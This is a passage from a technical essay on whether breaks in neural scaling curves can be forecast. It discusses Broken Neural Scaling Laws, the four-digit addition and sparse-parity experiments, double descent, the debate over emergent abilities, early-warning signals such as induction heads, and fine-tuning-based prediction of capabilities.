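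| Break width f | Share of the switch complete at d/2 | Shift in ln y at d/2 | Runs needed at d/2 | Runs needed at d/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.11 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 0.015 | 2 | 640,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.0001 | 42,000 | 4 × 10^18 |

At half the scale of the break, reducing the width from 0.25 to 0.1 multiplies the number of runs needed by about 24,000. Increasing the size of the break has a much smaller effect. With f = 0.1, a break ten times as large would still require about 420 runs.

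These figures are optimistic because c = 1 is a very large break. Most measured exponents lie below 0.4, so a change of 0.2 is substantial. A break of that size gives a fifth of the shift and needs 25 times as many runs, or about a million for f = 0.1. If half of the measured error is floor, the measured error shifts by only half as much, which quadruples the number of runs needed.

Averaging also removes only random scatter, and a learning rate that suits one model size slightly better than the next shifts every run at a given size in the same direction. To detect a shift of 0.01 per cent, researchers would have to keep all such differences below 0.01 per cent, which is much harder than repeating runs.

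If the cost of a run is proportional to x, 42,000 runs at half the break's scale cost as much as 10,500 runs at twice the break's scale, and a handful of the larger runs would show the new slope directly. The small runs' one advantage for safety work is that they could give a warning before anyone had trained the larger model. At a width of 0.25 or more, they might be worth the money if the measurements already came within a factor of about two of the break.

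### Detecting a break is not the same as locating it

The table assumes that the height and slope of the earlier power law are known exactly. In practice, they have to be estimated from the same measurements, and a slow bend looks a lot like a slightly steeper straight line.

Suppose the exponent goes from 0.1 to 0.3 through a break of width 1 at scale d, the floor is zero, and there are six measurements, each doubling the scale, from d/64 to d/2. At the last one, the break has already lowered the error by about 8 per cent. But a plain power law with an exponent of 0.12 misses the six points by 1 per cent on average and 1.6 per cent at most. With one run per point and 1 per cent noise, most people would accept that fit. At 100d, it predicts an error 2.1 times too high.

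With 16 runs per point, the noise falls to 0.25 per cent, low enough to show that the middle points lie above the line and the end points below it. That would be good evidence that the curve is steepening, but not of where the steepening ends.

This is because, in the approximation c·f·(x/d)^(1/f), the early sign of a break of a given width depends on c and d only through c·d^(−1/f). A small break nearby and a large break further away can therefore produce almost the same sign. The table compares how much two breaks of width 0.5, one with c = 0.2 at scale 1 and the other with c = 0.8 at scale 2, lower the error above the floor.

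| Scale | c = 0.2 at scale 1 | c = 0.8 at scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60% | 0.62% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 37% | 73% |
| 100 | 60% | 96% |

At scale 0.25, eleven runs with 1 per cent noise would be enough to detect either break. Telling the two breaks apart would take about 20,000 runs at that scale, even if everything else about the curve were known. Yet at scale 100 the two curves' remaining errors differ by a factor of nine. The RoboCasa fit described earlier, with a break trillions of times beyond the data and an absurd change of exponent, is an extreme case of the same problem.

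Caballero's reply also relies on the break having exactly the shape in the formula. In a BNSL, the exponent changes symmetrically on a logarithmic axis, so how the change starts implies how it ends. Nobody has shown that real breaks have this symmetry. If a real break begins gradually and ends abruptly, a BNSL fitted to its start would put the break in the wrong place, however small the noise.

### The four-digit addition experiment

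Caballero and colleagues tested the limit on a task with an unusually sharp break, adding two four-digit numbers. They trained a one-block transformer with two attention heads and roughly 200,000 parameters, using code based on minGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact public implementation. The horizontal axis was the number of training examples, from 144 to 1,008. Every training step used the whole training set and the same learning rate.

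A single point on the curve could take more than 1,000 runs of up to two hours each, or about 2,000 processor-hours, even though the network is tiny by current standards.

At around 415 examples, the curve changes to a steeper power law. The fitted BNSL follows the change well, and the curve has an inflection point on linear axes, which M1 to M3 can't produce. But the extrapolation was accurate only when the fit included points from training sets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the break location. Since the largest training set had 1,008 examples, the successful forecast reached at most 1.4 times the largest size used in the fit. So the experiment shows that BNSL can extrapolate past a sharp break after the data have crossed it, but not that it can predict the break in advance.

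*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* tests whether noise was the obstacle. It generates noise-free points from the BNSL fitted to the addition task and fits a new BNSL to them. The new fit recovers the rest of the curve only when it includes points at 415 examples or more, very close to the break. Removing the noise lowers the requirement from 720 to 415 but still doesn't allow a forecast from well before the break.

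In exact arithmetic, a fit made before the break should predict it. For any break width above zero, the curve is smooth enough that a perfectly known stretch of it, however short, determines all its constants. The failure must therefore come from the precision of the calculation and from the search. Computers usually store about 16 digits, and a fitting program stops when further adjustments no longer reduce the error noticeably, so a trace of the break in the eighth or tenth digit is easily lost. A better search might work from somewhat smaller training sets, but it wouldn't help with real measurements, which never have that many correct digits.

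The simulated points also came from a BNSL with one break, which made the test as favourable as possible in this respect. With real data, a forecaster doesn't know whether the curve has that form.

The paper has a companion plot for the same task, with training steps on the horizontal axis and the training set fixed at 992 examples. Each point averages more than 600 runs, and the fit has two breaks. As in nearly all the paper's plots, the fitted points lie around or next to the breaks. Most of the paper's many accurate extrapolations are therefore forecasts of what happens after a break that the fitted points already indicate.

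### Three implications

From the addition experiment, Caballero and colleagues draw three conclusions about how far anyone can predict a scaling curve.

1. If a curve has a sufficiently sharp break, there is a minimum scale that the data must reach before the curve can be extrapolated perfectly, even with infinitely many runs.
2. If another sufficiently sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, no current method can extrapolate the curve past it.
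3. If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest fitted point, the points below that break are often useless for extrapolation.

The third conclusion has exceptions, such as the distillation curve mentioned earlier. Where it holds, a sharp break can make most small-scale measurements irrelevant to the question they were meant to answer. Researchers tend to have many of these measurements because small models are cheap.

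The second conclusion means that the reader's objection largely holds, at least for sharp breaks, which are the ones people most want to predict. Researchers often call a sudden gain in ability "emergent", a "breakthrough" or a "phase transition". Caballero and colleagues define all of these terms as any scaling curve with at least one break, which covers almost every curve in their paper, including many with a slow and harmless bend. They describe the extreme cases as those with a large change in exponent and a small width, such as four-digit addition.

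The definition is too broad to match what most people mean by a breakthrough, but it separates two properties that the word combines. The size c determines how much a break matters, while the width f mainly determines how far in advance it can be seen. A huge gain could be visible well in advance if its break is wide, while even a modest gain would not be if its break is sharp.

Because detecting a coming break requires training runs, Caballero and colleagues expect organisations with more compute to forecast more accurately than those with less, such as universities. That seems right for wide breaks, but for sharp ones, a large organisation's main advantage is having enough compute to train past the break and measure the curve there.

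### Would a plain power law do any better?

A defender of BNSL can answer that a plain power law doesn't predict the next break either. If the data stop well before a sharp break, both formulas continue the current slope and miss by the same factor. The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on extrapolation in general, rather than a reason to prefer M1 or M2.

That answer is correct, but a BNSL can also predict breaks that don't exist. In the seven-point example earlier, it fit noise in the last two points as a change of slope, which a plain power law can't do. This extra freedom near the end of the data can make a BNSL's forecast worse than a plain power law's. On the five Caltech101 curves where BNSL did worst, the plain power law was more accurate every time.

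A BNSL has an advantage over a plain power law once some measurements lie beyond the break. Suppose the exponent changes sharply from 0.1 to 0.3 at scale d, and measurements are taken at each doubling of scale from d/16 to 8d, so that three of the eight lie beyond the break. A plain power law fitted to all eight has an exponent of 0.18, and its forecast at 100 times the largest measured scale is 1.9 times too high. After three more doublings, the forecast at 100 times the new largest scale is still 1.6 times too high, because the fit includes the points from before the break. With little noise, a BNSL can find the new exponent from the first two or three points beyond the break.

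There is a simpler way to recover, though. In *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, Caballero said that sigmoids, or S-shaped curves, don't extrapolate accurately and recommended BNSL instead. Lukas Finnveden replied that, to a first approximation, forecasting with a BNSL seemed to amount to three steps: plot the gap to the best possible performance on logarithmic axes, find the longest run of final points that lie roughly on a line, and extend the line. In the example above, this gives the right answer without a BNSL, because the points beyond a sharp break lie on their own straight line.

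Finnveden noted that his recipe leaves out a slow shift from one power law to another that is still going on when the data end. He did not know how much this mattered. If a break of width 1 takes the exponent from 0.1 to 0.3, a line through the points at d and 2d has an exponent of 0.22. At 200d, the line predicts an error 35 per cent too high, because the true exponent keeps rising towards 0.3. A BNSL could in principle predict the rest of the shift, and its extra constants are most useful in this situation.

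He also worried that real data are too noisy to fit a line through the last few points. For a score that rises from chance towards a maximum, he suggested treating the upper half of the S as a power law and fitting the points above about 50 per cent. That would mean that how fast a model moves away from guessing is a poor guide to how fast it later approaches the maximum. BNSL allows this because its exponents are independent, whereas an ordinary logistic curve ties the two rates together. Whether this holds for real tasks has to be tested. Hu and colleagues found BNSL and the logistic curve nearly tied, although on a different kind of forecast, which suggests that independent exponents don't always improve forecasts.

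### What a fit assumes beyond the last point

Anyone who extrapolates a BNSL fit with n breaks to a larger scale makes several assumptions that they can't test using the fitting error.

The main reason a fit with n breaks can't predict the next one is that its formula has no break n + 1. After the last fitted break, the exponent settles at c₀ plus the changes from all n breaks and stays there. Choosing n with a validation set doesn't help, because that only counts the breaks up to the largest available point. A result of n = 1 means that one break was enough to describe the data, but the whole curve may have more.

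If a break is still in progress at the last measured point, the forecast also assumes that the rest of it will mirror the part already measured. This makes a forecast from the middle of a bend more sensitive to the chosen formula than one from a straight stretch. Noise in a few points can shift d and f enough that a BNSL projects the steepening to end almost immediately or to continue for another factor of a thousand in scale.

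The floor has to stay the same too. A fit to small models may put it too high, in which case a forecast that the curve will level off is an artefact. Finally, everything not shown on the axis has to stay the same or keep changing in the same way. If the next model uses a different mixture of data, a new architecture or a retuned learning rate, its result may not lie on the old curve. It can be hard to tell afterwards whether such a model met a real break or belonged to a different curve.

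None of these assumptions is unreasonable for a short extrapolation. A plain power law makes most of them too, and also assumes that no break has happened yet. The danger with a BNSL is that its name and appearance suggest it accounts for future breaks, when it includes only breaks in the data it was fitted to.

### What an honest forecast range would include

Lee and colleagues point out that most existing methods for fitting scaling laws produce a single best curve (a point estimate). A range is better, but its width depends on which kinds of uncertainty it includes.

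Uncertainty about the constants is the easiest part to handle. A forecaster can refit the curve to many resamples of the data, and see how much the forecasts vary. The number of breaks should be chosen again for each resample. Lee and colleagues' network accounts for uncertainty in both the constants and the number of breaks, but by design its ranges leave out the chance of a new break after the last measurement.

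Including the chance of a break can change the predicted range a great deal. In an invented example, the measurements are perfect, the floor is zero, the current exponent is 0.2 and the error at the last measured point is 1. Each tenfold increase in scale brings a one-in-six chance of a sharp break, with at most one break in total. The break is equally likely to fall anywhere on the logarithmic scale axis, and equally likely to raise the exponent to 0.4 or lower it to zero.

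| Distance beyond the last point | Chance of a break on the way | Forecast without a break | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 6 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.76 |
| 100 times | 1 in 3 | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.76 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 2 | 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.76 |

A method that ignores new breaks would give no uncertainty here, because the data are perfect. The upper end of the range stays at 0.76 however far the forecast goes, because there is always about a 5 per cent chance that progress stops soon after the last measurement. The range is narrow enough for planning when the extrapolation is tenfold, but when it is thousandfold the highest plausible error is nine times the lowest.

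The range depends heavily on the assumed chance and size of a break. Neither can be estimated from the curve itself, so both have to come from other evidence, such as similar curves that already extend further. Without such evidence, it is more honest to give a conditional forecast, such as "0.40 at a hundred times the scale if the slope doesn't change", than a narrow range that leaves this condition unstated. The chance of a break may also differ greatly between measures. Upstream loss usually follows a smooth curve, while 28 of the 46 downstream tasks that Lourie and colleagues sorted were irregular in some way.

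Most comparisons of these formulas use RMSLE, which can't score such ranges. It measures the distance between a single predicted curve and the held-out points, so it gives no credit for recognising that a break was possible. A fairer test would collect many curves, ask for a 90 per cent range on each, and count how often the held-out point falls inside. It would also need to include curves that break after the fitted points end, about as often as they occur in practice. Leaving them out because no formula could have predicted them would make every method look more reliable than it is.

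## What evidence can locate a break before the curve reaches it?

A curve measured only below a sharp break shows almost no sign of it, so forecasting the break requires evidence from outside that curve. Researchers have looked for such evidence in runs that vary a second quantity, in breaks whose cause they understand, in finer scoring of the same answers, and in the network itself. Each of these has worked in some cases, usually when the break was close to the measured range.

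### Crossing the break where it is cheap

A break in one quantity usually moves when another quantity changes. In UNSL, a break involving parameters N and training steps T lies along N^r·T^s = δ, and the exponents r and s also determine how much the slope changes in each. A researcher can therefore cross the break with small networks, measure both changes of slope, and calculate where the break lies for larger networks.

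If the exponent for parameters (N) rises by 0.2 at the break and the exponent for steps (T) rises by 0.4, then N·T² is constant along the break. If a network of one million parameters reaches the break at 100,000 steps, a network of 100 million should reach it at 10,000. Compute is roughly proportional to N·T, so the small network gets there with a tenth of the compute. If both exponents rose by the same amount, N·T would be constant along the break, and networks of every size would need about the same compute to reach it.

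Caballero and colleagues tried this on sparse parity, a task that *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used to study sudden learning. The input is a string of n bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among k particular bits is odd or even. Nothing in the input marks those k bits, and with n = 40 and k = 4 there are 91,390 possible sets. A guess based on a set with even one wrong bit does no better than chance. The loss therefore stays flat for the first few hundred training steps and then drops.

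Caballero and colleagues trained plain fully connected networks of different widths, with 80,000 new examples at each step, and averaged more than 100 runs for each point. UNSL extrapolated the results accurately. On the same task, it also extrapolated to scales ten times larger in several quantities at once. Caballero and colleagues varied the number of fitted points from 9 to 900 and report that a small number was enough.

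Caballero and colleagues then generated noise-free points from the fitted formula to imitate an unlimited supply of runs, as Caballero's earlier team had done for four-digit addition. The fitted points still had to lie close to the break, as measured by the shortest distance between the break and the region the points enclose. They don't give a number for how short that distance must be.

This is a looser limit than the one for a single curve, because the break is now a line and the runs can approach it wherever that takes the least compute. But the estimate only works if the rest of the line is straight, and Barak and colleagues found two cases on parity tasks where such a line bends. Widening the network reduced the number of steps needed to learn until the number levelled off. The number of steps also grew as a power of the string length n, but the exponent increased for longer strings.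 In both cases, a straight line through the small runs would have put the break too early.

Breaks move with size in language models too, but their timing varies a lot between runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts each. Larger models learned to continue a repeated sequence earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each size from 160 million parameters up, while some smaller models still failed after 143,000 steps. Small runs could therefore help predict when the break happens on average, but not when it happens in a particular large run.

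That variation between runs can also give early warning of a break. If every run jumps suddenly but at its own random time, the average over runs is the share that have already jumped, so it rises gradually, and the first runs to jump show that others may follow. Sparse parity gives no such warning. Barak and colleagues ran one small version a million times, and no run succeeded near the start of training.

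### Breaks with a known cause

In double descent, theory can correctly predict where the peak will be before anyone has measured it. The peak occurs near the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly.

Suppose least squares is fit to n training examples with p independent, normally distributed features of variance 1, and labels that contain random noise of variance 1. It estimates one coefficient per feature. When p is far below n, each estimate draws on many examples and most of the noise cancels. As p approaches n, some combination of features hardly varies in the training data, and matching the noise along it takes very large coefficients. New examples do vary along that combination, so the predictions for them are far off.

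If X is the n × p table of features, with one row per example, the coefficient errors have covariance matrix (XᵀX)^(−1). The excess error, meaning the squared error on new examples beyond their own noise, is the sum of that matrix's diagonal entries. For normally distributed features, the excess error averages p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1.

With more parameters (p) than examples (n), infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. If we take the set with the smallest sum of squares, the noise contributes n/(p − n − 1), which shrinks as p grows. The table uses n = 100.

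| Parameters p | Excess error from noise | Average training error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 98 | 98 | 0.02 |
| 102 | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0 |

Above 100 parameters the total error also includes some signal that the smallest-coefficient fit misses, which the table leaves out.

A forecaster can locate the threshold from the training error column. On average, training error equals 1 − p/n, a straight line in p, so measurements at 10 and 50 parameters are enough to place the threshold at 100. Over the same range, the excess error only rises from 0.11 to 1.02, and someone without the theory would have no reason to expect a peak of about 100 or a fall after it.

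In deep networks the peak also comes near the size at which training error reaches zero, but no formula gives its exact location, and Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb is only a rough guide. A forecaster would have to train several small networks to completion, plot their training error against size, and extrapolate to zero. That should locate the region of the peak, though training error may not fall linearly with size.

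The peak's height is harder to predict. In the regression it is proportional to the noise variance, and in deep networks clean labels or early stopping can remove the peak. The theory therefore predicts where error might rise, but determining whether it will requires a separate measurement.

Few breaks have a cause this well understood. U-shaped scaling may occur because medium-sized models do an easier distractor task instead of the intended one, but this explanation doesn't predict the scale at which larger models should recover.

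### Scoring the same answers more finely

Some breaks may come from the way researchers score answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual gains look sudden. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and the tokens are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens entirely right with probability q^L. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that independence isn't strictly true but find that it describes the published curves reasonably well. For answers ten tokens long:

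| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Exact matches | Expected exact matches out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 2.8% | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% | 32 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 105 |

Accuracy per token rises by half between the first row and the last, while exact matches rise 58-fold. Sampling can make the start of the exact-match curve look even flatter, because a test of 300 questions has about a one in six chance of recording no correct answers when the true rate is 0.6 per cent.

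If the loss per token follows a smooth curve, the jump in exact matches is predictable. The exact-match rate is e^(−L·ℓ), where L is the answer length in tokens and ℓ is the loss per token, so the rate for ten-token answers reaches 50 per cent when ℓ falls to 0.069. A forecaster can fit a curve to ℓ using small models that still score almost zero on exact match, then extrapolate to the scale at which ℓ reaches 0.069.

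The scoring rule can't make a jump fast, however. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.6 to 0.9 means cutting the loss nearly fivefold. That takes a 550-fold increase in scale if the loss falls with exponent 0.25, and about a seven-million-fold increase if the exponent is 0.1. For the jump to happen within a tenfold increase in scale, the exponent must be about 0.7, so the loss on that task must already be falling much faster than upstream loss usually does.

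Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models gave exactly correct answers more often than chance.

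In published BIG-Bench results, researchers marked which combinations of task, measure and model family showed sudden gains. More than 92 per cent of those combinations used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which depends on the probability given to each option.

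Later work found jumps that survive a change of measure:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored model checkpoints on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and C-Eval, a Chinese equivalent. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small models on addition from different random starts. Even when scored by the largest loss on any single token, the models fell into separate good and bad clusters.
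- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues counted jumps on BIG-Bench. One of their tests used a score that divides the total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring model sizes. The survey gives the example of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Most people would call that a jump, but the test gives it 8.5, far below the threshold of 100 that the survey attributes to the method. This objection doesn't affect the 92 per cent figure, which came from cases that people had marked by hand.

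In Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia results, the probability of a single correct token stays near zero and then shoots up, but plotting probability can hide earlier progress. A rise from 0.001 to 0.02 is invisible on an ordinary plot, although the loss has fallen from 6.9 to 3.9. The loss on the correct token is therefore better to plot when looking for an early sign. The clusters in *Random Scaling* are stronger evidence than the Pythia results because they appear in the loss itself.

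Rescoring needs no new training runs. If it turns a jump into a smooth curve, an ordinary extrapolation is enough, but if the jump remains, the loss on that task has a real break and the forecaster needs other evidence.

### Progress inside the network

The weights can change steadily while the loss stays flat, which is how Barak and colleagues explain learning on sparse parity. Each training step adjusts every weight, and the average adjustment is slightly different for the k bits that determine the label than for the rest. In the simplest case they analyse, a single unit with equal starting weights, this difference scales as n^(−(k−1)/2) for strings of n bits, and detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. For n = 40 and k = 4, that is around 64,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

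These small differences add up over many steps, but the loss hardly moves until the weights on all k bits have grown. Barak and colleagues proved that the error in an idealised network stays above 49 per cent for almost all of training. They also tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew steadily through the plateau, and behaved differently when the network was training on pure noise.

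Most of the variation in when a run succeeded came from its starting weights rather than the order of the examples, so the time of the break is partly settled before training begins. To forecast a break from a measure that rises beforehand, we also need a predicted time, a range around it, and a record of how often the measure rises without a break following.

Howe (2026) looked for such evidence in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. One set of experiments studied induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Induction heads are thought to depend on a simpler part, the previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, differing only in their random initialization, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The ability to copy repeated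 text appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps.

The time at which the previous-token head formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which copying appeared across the 30 runs (correlation 0.977), with a median warning of 975 steps. The best threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so it detected the change as it happened. Finer scoring also showed an early, gradual improvement in copying before the jump, but the timing of that improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump, so it was useless for forecasting.

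Howe then held the rule fixed, predicting that the change would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it on new runs. The prediction was correct in all 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. Howe also removed the repetition from some runs so that copying could not develop, and these runs produced no false alarms.

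The rule failed two further tests. In a language where attending to the previous token is useful for its own sake, the alarm went off on all 10 runs that could never learn to copy. Also requiring an early improvement in copying removed those false alarms. Separately, halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between alarm and change. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, under which the alarm comes at about 84 per cent of the time to the change. The new rule was right on all 5 runs at a held-out learning rate.

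Forecasting was harder for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but does well on new ones only much later, and often suddenly. Howe used 466 runs on modular arithmetic and images of digits. The best forecaster gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay, on new runs of the same kind. It gave almost no warning when Howe changed the training in a way that held the overall size of the weights fixed, because it had used that size to track how far training had progressed. Alarm thresholds fitted to one kind of task did not work on the other. A measure that needed no labels appeared to give 34,200 steps' warning but failed on new runs, where it mostly detected Howe's changes to the training.

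These results come from one researcher's work on small networks, but the failures are informative. The successful alarms depended on knowing how the ability is built, which nobody knows for most abilities of large models. They also came late. When an alarm comes 84 per cent of the way to the change, the change occurs at only 1.19 times the number of training steps already run.

Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of a model that had just learned a task into its previous checkpoint, which had not learned it, and most of the ability appeared. This identifies the missing part but requires the later model, so it can't forecast the break. It could show researchers which attention patterns to watch for in the next run.

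### Fine-tuning small models

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, forecast abilities using models that don't yet have them. Fine-tuning a small model on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. The amount of fine-tuning data is therefore another quantity that shifts the break. The researchers observe the break where this data is plentiful and extrapolate its position to where there is almost none.

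They plot accuracy against pretraining loss L, because models of different sizes with the same loss perform similarly. The curve for each amount of fine-tuning is a flat line with a corner,

accuracy = B + A·max(E − L, 0),

where B is the score near chance, A the slope after the corner, and E the loss at which accuracy starts to rise. The corner moves with the number of fine-tuning examples D as

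E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C.

After fitting k, α and C, Snell and colleagues predict the corner for a model with no fine-tuning by setting D to the small number of examples an ordinary prompt would contain.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks, the prediction fell within 0.1 nats (units of loss) of the true corner. They then left out the later checkpoints to measure how early a forecast could succeed, expressed as the training compute needed to show the ability divided by the compute of the best model in the fit.

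| Task | Compute in advance |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from models weaker than these failed. The GSM8K figure is based on the earliest successful forecast, although a slightly later one fell outside the 0.1-nat limit, probably because of noise.

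A forecast within the 0.1-nat limit can also count as successful and still be off by a factor of two or more in scale. In the group's example with Meta's Llama 2 models, a fall of 0.15 nats corresponds to growth from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. If the loss falls evenly with the logarithm of size, 0.1 nats is nearly a threefold change in size, which is comparable with the forecast's lead. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1 nats.

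The LLaMA 2 example concerns APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which all three models scored below 0.2 per cent. The method forecasts that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 that large. A more useful test compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different text. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, the method correctly predicted which version would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss.

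Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the corner. It might speed up a change that would have come anyway, or bring out an ability that is already there. They also doubt that the method will work as well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent, since fine-tuning on one task may not supply the other skills. The method shows only where improvement starts, not the slope afterwards. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats reliable loss thresholds for abilities such as strategic planning as a goal for future research.
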